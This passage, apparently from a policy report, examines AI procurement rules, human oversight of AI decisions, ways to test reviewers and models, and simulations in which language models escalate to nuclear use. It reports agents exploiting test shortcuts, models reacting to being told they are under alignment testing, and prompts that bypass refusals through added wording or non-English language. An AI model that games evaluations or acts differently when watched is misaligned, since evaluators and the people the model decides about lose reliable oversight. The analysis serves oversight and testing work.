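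Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including contracts in which those companies are subcontractors. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security, and must report it to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements, according to its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

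The phrase "any lawful use" comes from Hegseth's January order, not from NSPM-11. NSPM-11 addresses what a supplier is able to do, and a contractual promise does not give the supplier the technical means to shut off a model. A purely contractual ban on autonomous weapons could therefore be compatible with section 2(c), although a government lawyer could argue that threatening to withdraw a licence amounts to preventing use.

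Safety software that the supplier runs is more likely to conflict with section 2(c) of the memorandum. If OpenAI can block a request or change its filters during an operation, it has close to the power that the section is meant to remove. The government could approve the filters in advance, but the wording leaves unclear whether approval would permit blocking or only modification. On a strict reading, the memorandum allows only limits that the supplier cannot enforce.

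The memorandum also bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This ban covers only part of Anthropic's other exception, since Amodei's example was the lawful purchase of data. The memorandum has no matching rule against fully autonomous weapons.

### Can anyone verify a limit on a classified network?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department or a contractor has deployed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Cloud providers and the department must test a new version before it reaches the network.

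Those facts give less reason to fear that Anthropic would disable Claude during a battle. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court still ruled for the department, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, any supplier that trains a model to refuse some requests might pose a similar risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court that the ruling could discourage developers from building in safeguards at all.

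To check the limit on autonomous weapons, an inspector would have to see what the model was connected to and whether a person with authority approved each attack before it began. Access to the prompts would not be enough. Suppose a program sends a model descriptions of five vehicles and asks which one to attack first. An officer might read the answer and decide, or the program might pass the answer straight to a launcher. Only the second arrangement breaks the contract, but the prompt, the answer and the risk score are the same in both.

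Training the model to refuse has the same problem. The model can still refuse when it runs on a classified network, and the department can test for this there. But the model can't reliably detect whether an officer will read its answer. If Anthropic trained it to refuse every request to rank vehicles for attack, it would also refuse requests from an officer, whose use the contract allows. If it answered whenever the prompt mentioned human approval, a program could get an answer by including those words.

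The department holds the evidence of whether the limit has been kept, so it is in effect checking its own compliance. A contract could change that by requiring the department to keep a list of every system that can act on the model's output and a record of who approved each use of force. An inspector with the right clearance, employed by neither the supplier nor the unit using the model, could compare the two and report only whether the limit had been kept. The inspector would have no power to stop an operation, so the supplier would not gain the control that section 2(c) forbids.

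## Human judgment and review: what is required and what it achieves

An officer can approve every attack without considering any of them, and a log of the approvals may not reveal this. Governments have tried to address this problem by describing the human involvement they expect. US military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", many states and campaigners at the UN want "meaningful human control", and the EU's AI Act requires "human oversight". The three standards differ in what a reviewer must know, have time for and be able to change.

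### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States explained this wording, which comes from the Pentagon's weapons directive, at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2016. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016), speaking for the delegation, said that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. He also argued that the relationship between people and a weapon extends throughout its development and use, and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". On this view, engineers exercise judgment when they set a weapon's limits, as do commanders when they choose where to send it.

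According to Reaching Critical Will, the delegation argued at the same meeting that no single standard fits every case and that policy has to be flexible. A US white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), states that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. In the white paper, human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is broader than manual control and does not require it.

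A flexible standard for human judgment is justified because the time available for review varies. A sailor who had to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles would probably lose the ship, so the useful judgment is the captain's decision to switch the gun on. A headquarters with a week to choose which fuel depots to strike can't cite lack of time as a reason to skip reviewing each one. A fixed minimum of ten minutes per target would be impossible to meet on the ship and might require too little review of the depots.

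The drawback is that nobody outside the department can tell when a weapon fails to meet the requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The requirement also concerns design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing its operator to exercise judgment, even if the operator never does. However, a separate provision requires the people who authorise and operate weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

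The directive is more specific about what operators need to know. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls and see which actions are theirs and which are the system's. They must also get clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive sets no minimum time for any of this.

### Meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch (2018) told a UN meeting that states add words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to "human control" to emphasise that the control should not be illusory. States have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) wanted people to keep meaningful control over the selection of targets and "over every individual attack". That is stricter than the American standard, which a captain can meet by switching on a gun without controlling each of its shots.

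Article 36, the campaign group that did much to spread the phrase, listed its main elements in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended result, how the technology works and the place where it will operate. People should be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. The officer with a list of five fuel depots would therefore need to know how the model ranks sites and how often it is wrong, and have recent information about who lives nearby.

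Forty-two states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. Their position overlaps with that of states that want more flexibility. British policy, for example, promises "meaningful human control", the first group's term, but through "context-appropriate human involvement", which keeps the flexibility the second group wants. Several states have pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States has refused fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations. The two sides now disagree less about wording than about whether a minimum level of human control should bind a commander who considers it inappropriate.

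### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the most detailed description of a reviewer. Suppliers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it
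- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some biometric identification systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to check every output, and it sets no minimum time for a check.

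In the disability case, a short course could give the official the required understanding, so the main doubt is whether the official has enough time. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at 90 seconds a file, but the agency could reply that its system allows a closer review and the official chose not to do one. The provision on automation bias is similarly weak, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still miss a wrong refusal.

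| Standard | What the reviewer must know | Time | What the reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | How to operate the weapon, its status and what it will do | Depends on the weapon and situation | Whether to use the weapon and which functions are on, but not necessarily each attack |
| Meaningful human control, as campaigners describe it | The aim, the technology and the surroundings | Enough to judge and intervene | The choice of target and each attack |
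| Human oversight under Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, the meaning of its output and the risk of automation bias | No minimum | Any output, and whether the system runs at all |

A reviewer could meet any standard in this table and still miss most of the model's mistakes, because none requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors.

### Why the override rate settles nothing

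Agencies often do have the override rate. It looks like a measure of review, but it mixes the model's quality with the reviewer's:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + share of correct outputs × share of those wrongly changed

The official in the disability case reversed 6 of 300 proposed refusals, an override rate of 2 per cent. If the official never reversed a correct refusal, the second half of the formula is zero. Even then, the same six reversals could occur in offices with very different numbers of wrong refusals.

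| Wrong refusals proposed | Reversed | Share of errors caught | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 86% | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 24 |
| 50 | 6 | 12% | 44 |

An agency that sees only the six reversals cannot tell which row describes its own case. In the top row, a good model has a careful reviewer. In the middle row, the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the official catches one error in five, so the reversal rate is again 2 per cent (10 per cent × 20 per cent). The bottom row matches the earlier supposition that experienced officers would have granted 44 of the 294 claims the official refused, provided that those officers were always right.

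The override rate is even less informative without the simplifying assumption. The official could have missed all 30 wrong refusals and reversed 6 of the 270 correct ones, and the rate would still be 2 per cent.

A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake. An official told to reverse at least 5 per cent of proposals could comply by picking files at random. Comparing officials with one another is more useful. If an agency assigns files at random, each official should receive about the same proportion of wrong proposals. An official who reverses 1 per cent and a colleague who reverses 8 per cent must then be reviewing differently, though the comparison does not show which of them is right.

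### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how often an official catches wrong proposals by putting mistakes into the queue on purpose. It could take 20 closed claims that a panel of experienced officers granted after full review and prepare a convincing proposal to refuse each one, perhaps by leaving a medical letter out of the summary. It then mixes these files with ordinary ones and counts how many of the planted refusals the official reverses. If the official signs one, the case system has to stop the refusal letter from going out.

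If the official reverses 4 of the 20, the official catches about 20 per cent of errors. Dividing the ordinary override rate of 2 per cent by 20 per cent gives an error rate of about 10 per cent, as in the office where 24 wrong refusals stand. If the official reverses 17, the share caught is 85 per cent and the error rate is about 2.4 per cent, so only about one wrong refusal stands. Twenty files is a small sample, but it is enough to separate these two cases because the standard 95 per cent margins of error do not overlap. They run from roughly 8 to 42 per cent for the poor reviewer and from 64 to 95 per cent for the good one.

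The agency should also plant correct refusals, to learn how often the official wrongly changes them. The formula then becomes:

error rate = (override rate − share of correct outputs wrongly changed) ÷ (share of errors caught − share of correct outputs wrongly changed)

If reviewers wrongly change 1 per cent of correct refusals and catch 20 per cent of errors, an override rate of 2 per cent implies an error rate of about 5 per cent. About 16 of the 300 proposals would be wrong, and reviewers would miss about 13 of them.

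The result depends on how realistic the planted files are. If a planted summary names the wrong claimant, almost anyone will spot it, and the agency will overestimate its reviewers. The files should copy mistakes that the model is known to make, although an agency can't copy the kinds it has never noticed. Planting errors too often also inflates the result, because people tend to miss more when what they are searching for is rare, and a reviewer who meets a planted error every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Airport security services, whose software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, face the same problem.

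Armed forces can't safely test reviewers by planting errors in live operations, because a false target that the reviewer missed might lead to a strike. They would have to plant the errors in exercises, where officers know that nobody will die and may review less carefully, or more carefully because someone is watching.

### What experiments have found

Laboratory studies of automation bias work in much the same way, since the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify a pictured aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice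 was right and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and ten real ones, some of them without advice.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it before they know enough to doubt it. But the switching rate has the same defect as an override rate, because it doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when practising, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to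 take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

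The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures may be too high. According to the paper, they cover advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If so, some people counted as rejecting correct advice may already have agreed with it and had no reason to change their answer.

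People can die when operators trust an automated system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence system, in which three people died. They attribute the deaths partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification and partly to a practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

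The evidence from civil servants is mixed as well. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2022, including one with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

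None of these studies tested a language model, which can supply a page of reasons as well as an answer. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did, though its subjects were doctors. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored about 73 per cent overall, against about 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

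### Green's argument against oversight rules

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires review may improve a system's reputation more than it protects the people the system is used to judge. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He cited evidence that people cannot reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and that their overrides often make results worse. He argued that policies that still count a person as a safeguard give false reassurance. They let agencies adopt tools that would be hard to defend without human review, and draw attention away from whether a tool suits the decision at all. Green also warned that these policies can shift blame to the reviewer.

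The disability case shows how legitimation could work. A model that wrongly refused 30 people in a day, unchecked, would be difficult to justify to a legislature. Adding an official reduces the wrongful refusals only to 24, but the agency can now say that a human makes every decision. That claim may also bring the system under lighter rules. For example, the US personnel office's rule on independent review can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category.

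A 2026 revision of the Department of Homeland Security's AI policy illustrates Green's concern about rules that rely on a person's presence. The department still bans relying solely on AI output to deny government benefits or make arrests, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, but having an official glance at each proposal may be enough to comply. The revision also requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, whereas the previous version required it for AI used in any significant or final agency decision. The chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the policy, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception complies with law and government-wide rules.

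Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public could then review and approve that justification. Green does not propose removing people from the process.

His argument depends on how many of the same people officials would have wrongly refused without the model, which the 24 wrong refusals don't show. If officials would have wrongly refused 40, the model with weak review is an improvement. An agency could make that case under Green's proposal, but it would first have to measure its officials' own errors.

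### Do training, time and better design fix review?

The usual reply to Green is that an agency can remove the causes of poor review by training reviewers, giving them enough time and changing what they see on the screen. The assumption that training works is already part of international policy. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias.

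The cadets' results are the best military evidence for training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching explains them, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They were more likely than the civilians to study science or engineering, and they got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but not for every difference between people who seek a military career and people who don't. The civilians also answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets three years later. Two of the three researchers have ties to institutions whose approach the results support: Horowitz helped to write the Pentagon's current weapons directive, and Samotin works at West Point.

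Other results suggest that a little training might not help. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched more readily than people with none, so a one-day course could conceivably increase reliance on the model. The physicians were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

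The Pentagon may also lack the staff to train people well. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials told the auditors that more access to expertise would help them. But the division that helps manage education on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

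Review takes time, since an official can't find an omitted letter in a file there is no time to open. How much extra time helps is less clear. In the aircraft experiments, people relied on advice slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Evidence from real operations is disputed. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target proposed by a system called Lavender in Gaza. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use is better explained by the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving each officer more time would not have solved the main problem, which was a decision made higher up about how much error to tolerate.

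Review procedures can use up the time available for judgment. The Cove's contributor proposes that a legal officer ask the commander five questions before an AI-recommended strike, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. But in the contributor's own scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each question and answer. The article does allow a unit to shorten its checks when time is limited, and it proposes a second approver for riskier strikes.

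Changing the interface has more direct experimental support. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made users think before accepting the AI's answer, for example by having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than explaining the answer did. Users liked those designs least. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review, which similarly found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent checking. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph on why a claim should fail might therefore weaken the official's review.

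Asking reviewers for their own judgment first does not always stop them from following wrong advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and the civilians still followed wrong advice in an estimated 18 per cent of the trials that contained it. Most offices show the proposal before the official has formed a view, so their reviewers may do worse. Asking for a judgment first also uses up much of the time the model was meant to save.

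A better model can also make review harder. People make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and officials become less careful and catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 60 per cent. Wrong refusals that stand would fall from 12 in 300 to between 2 and 3, so claimants would be better off. But almost all of the improvement would come from the model, and an agency that credited its reviewers would be unprepared if the next version were worse.

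The reply to Green is therefore plausible for interface design, weaker for training and mostly untested for time. Even if it is right, an agency that relies on any of these remedies has to show that they work in its own office, which is Green's main demand. The disability agency could plant errors to measure the share the official catches, change the training, time and screen, and then measure again. If the share caught rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the wrong refusals that stand would fall from 24 to 6, and the agency could fairly describe review as a safeguard. If it rose only to 30 per cent, 21 people would still lose benefits they were owed, and the agency would have to justify using the model without relying on the official's review.

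## Testing a model before and after it is allowed to act

If reviewers miss most of a model's mistakes, the people affected by its decisions depend on the model making few. An agency can estimate how many mistakes the model makes by testing it before use and checking samples of its work afterwards. The agency also has to test whether the model stays within its permitted autonomy, because a model that assesses claims well may still close a file it should have referred to an official.

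### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's weapons directive requires verification and validation of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. The directive also calls for tests in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy that uses countermeasures. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. A semi-autonomous missile that is exempt from senior review must still go through these tests.

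The directive sets no pass mark for testing. It calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Some flexibility is understandable, since a jammer that disables the wrong radio usually does less harm than a missile that hits the wrong building. But the directive does not specify a number of trials, so "rigorous" testing could mean 30 or 30,000.

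If a system changes after its first operational tests, it needs further testing. The directive organises this testing by operating state, which is the system's status at a given moment. A missile's states might be waiting, searching, tracking and attacking, and engineers can list the permitted moves between them. If an update adds a state, they test the new one. A language model has no comparable list. Its output depends on all the text it receives, so an update could change its answer in any situation, and testers can't tell from the update which situations to test.

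M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to test a model before putting it to a high-impact use. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in practice, but the memorandum sets no pass mark. Many agencies rent a model without access to its code or training data. They may query the model and examine its answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. With the second method, the supplier is testing its own product. Once the system is running, the agency must watch for changes in the system, its data and the circumstances of its use.

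In NSPM-11, the White House ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them to two White House officials. The White House set no date for publishing the methods and expected some of them to be classified, so outsiders may never see all of them. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

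The memorandum's public text defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the designers did not intend. Neither definition includes a number. A CFR analysis interprets the overall standard as requiring a system that people test before deployment, monitor while it runs and can cut off when it goes wrong. It adds that the value of a standard depends on how well people can verify it.

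The three sets of rules treat the same language model differently depending on its job.

| What the model does | Weapons directive | M-25-21 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks targets for a launcher that fires without approval | Covers the model as part of the weapon | Does not apply | Applies |
| Lists targets for an officer to approve | Covers the missile but probably not the model | Does not apply | Applies |
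| Proposes refusals of disability benefits | Does not apply | Applies if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Does not apply |

Of the three, only NSPM-11 requires testing a model in the role described in the second row. The quality of that testing depends on methods that the public may not be able to read.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the disability agency tests its model on 300 claims, compares each answer with the ruling of an expert panel and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one claim passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent claims all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

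(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the agency then uses the model for 50,000 decisions, the test result can't rule out about 500 failures, though the model might make no mistakes.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in 50,000 decisions |
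|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

If the model gets one claim wrong out of 300, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, which allows nearly 800 failures.

Armed forces would need far more than 300 tests to be confident in a model used in a fast campaign. A model that correctly identified all 300 sites in a test could still misidentify about 130 of the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon reported in Iran. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to one in 13,000 would take 39,000 tests without an error, and testers would have to know the true identity of every site.

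The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the agency made its 300 claims by producing ten versions of each of 30 real files with different names and dates, the model would probably handle all ten versions of a file alike. The agency would then learn little more than it could from 30 tests, and the bound would be closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

### Testing runs of many steps

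If an agent is 99 per cent reliable at each step and its errors are independent, it completes 40 steps without an error about 67 per cent of the time. If no two errors ever fell in the same run, 40 per cent of runs would contain an error and 60 per cent would be clean. If the errors all fell together, 1 per cent of runs would be wrong at every step and the rest would be clean. The success rate for a 40-step run can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 99 per cent with the same reliability per step.

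Errors in real runs are often linked. An agent that misreads a date in the second step may use the wrong date in the next thirty, or may notice and correct the mistake. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research in which small early mistakes spread through later turns, and in which models that did well on single questions struggled to stay consistent over longer exchanges.

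An agency should therefore test complete runs. Testing steps one by one is also inefficient. If errors are independent, each step would have to succeed about 99.975 per cent of the time for 99 per cent of 40-step runs to succeed, and showing that would take about 12,000 error-free steps. Three hundred error-free runs contain the same number of steps and give the same bound without assuming anything about how errors are linked within a run.

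Scoring an agent's run is harder than scoring an answer, because the agent can reach the right result by an unacceptable method. Testers therefore have to read the logs as well as the results. According to research that Lassiter and Bent summarise, agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores on standard tests, and evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. For example, an agent asked to find missing payslips might copy the answers from a folder that the testers left open.

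Average scores can also hide the most serious errors. The Tool Dexterity Index, another measure in Lassiter and Bent's survey, gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with 95 good uses and 5 misuses scores 0.90, whether the misuses were opening five wrong files or closing five people's claims. MultiCAT-Bench, a set of tool-use tests, offers a better basis for testing permission because it gives an agent credit for making no call when none is needed. An agency could use the same approach for cases in which the agent should stop and ask an official.

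### When the inputs or the model change

A failure rate describes a particular model working on a particular mixture of cases. Suppose 3 of the agency's 300 test claims included a handwritten medical letter, and the model handled all three correctly. A new rule then lets family doctors write by hand, and 10,000 of the next 50,000 claims include such a letter. The overall bound of 1 per cent no longer applies, because it held only while handwritten letters were rare. For three tests without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent, so the results are compatible with as many as 6,300 failures among those 10,000 claims.

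The language of the input can also change. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites evidence that models express different values in different languages, and that prompts in languages other than English can bypass safety measures. A test in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle a claim written in Arabic or an intelligence report in Russian.

In war, the enemy deliberately changes the model's inputs. If a model recognises fuel depots by the lorries outside, the enemy can park lorries next to an empty shed. The quick reprogramming that the weapons directive requires would help, but each change also makes the earlier test results less relevant. Forces will be most tempted to skip the retest in the middle of a campaign.

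Chupilkin (2026) warns in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that companies can change the models behind their online services without notice. He recorded the exact model, provider and time for every answer. An agency needs the same details to know which model it tested, and its contract should require the supplier to keep that version available.

When the version changes, the agency can repeat its 300 tests, but the new result will be weaker evidence if the supplier has already seen the test claims. Engineers could have adjusted the model until it passed on those claims without improving it on others. The agency should keep some claims private and replace them regularly. Until it retests, the old bound applies to the new version only if both versions behave alike, which is what the test is meant to check.

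### Models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test a model on thousands of real wars, so they use simulated ones. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries, and another model described the consequences of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models.

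Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then compared the teams' responses with ones simulated by language models. The models' answers "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario", according to a passage quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The human players make this study unusually useful because their responses show whether the scenario would lead people to escalate too. The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old.

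#### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

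| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, but signalling covers alerts and posturing in which nobody fires a weapon. The percentages in the bottom row represent only one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2, and the accident rule caused both of the GPT-5.2 cases. GPT-5.2's own choices in those two games were still extreme: a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

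The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games. An evaluator who ran only the open-ended games would have called it restrained. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time limit as well as the scenario, but he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines, which also differed.

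The tournament gives weaker evidence about how the models would advise a real president. The prompts gave some leaders risk-tolerant or unpredictable personalities, and some scenarios stressed that an opportunity might not return, so a model that escalated may have been playing its assigned role. No human players faced the same choices, so Payne's description of the rates as remarkably high relies on a comparison with historical leaders, who knew that the weapons were real.

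#### Strikes on civilians

The reported rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent for breaches of humanitarian law come from Drinkall's study, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulated air conflicts each. In each simulation, one model ran all six countries, and each country could take three actions on each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

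Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one civilian strike in 16.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Civilian strikes made up a much smaller share of individual decisions, since a run contained 252 choices if the countries used all their actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes a run, or about 1.4 per cent of those choices, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9, or under 0.4 per cent. Picking actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes a run, so the models mostly avoided civilian targets. Even so, a planning tool that proposed civilian strikes at LLaMA-3.1's rate, about one in every 73 actions, would be unacceptable.

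The strikes also became more harmful as the runs went on. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value drawn from past attacks. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would not have shown the increase.

With 30 runs per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 6 to 35 per cent for Gemini-2.5 and 47 to 83 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is probably real under these conditions. The rates could change with the options offered. Drinkall notes that making half of the options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the results do not predict the behaviour of models adapted for military use. The study has no human comparison, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested.

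#### Telling a model that it is being tested

Chupilkin's experiment is another reason to be cautious about all of these results. In 2026 he asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each scenario described five factors as high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model answered all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

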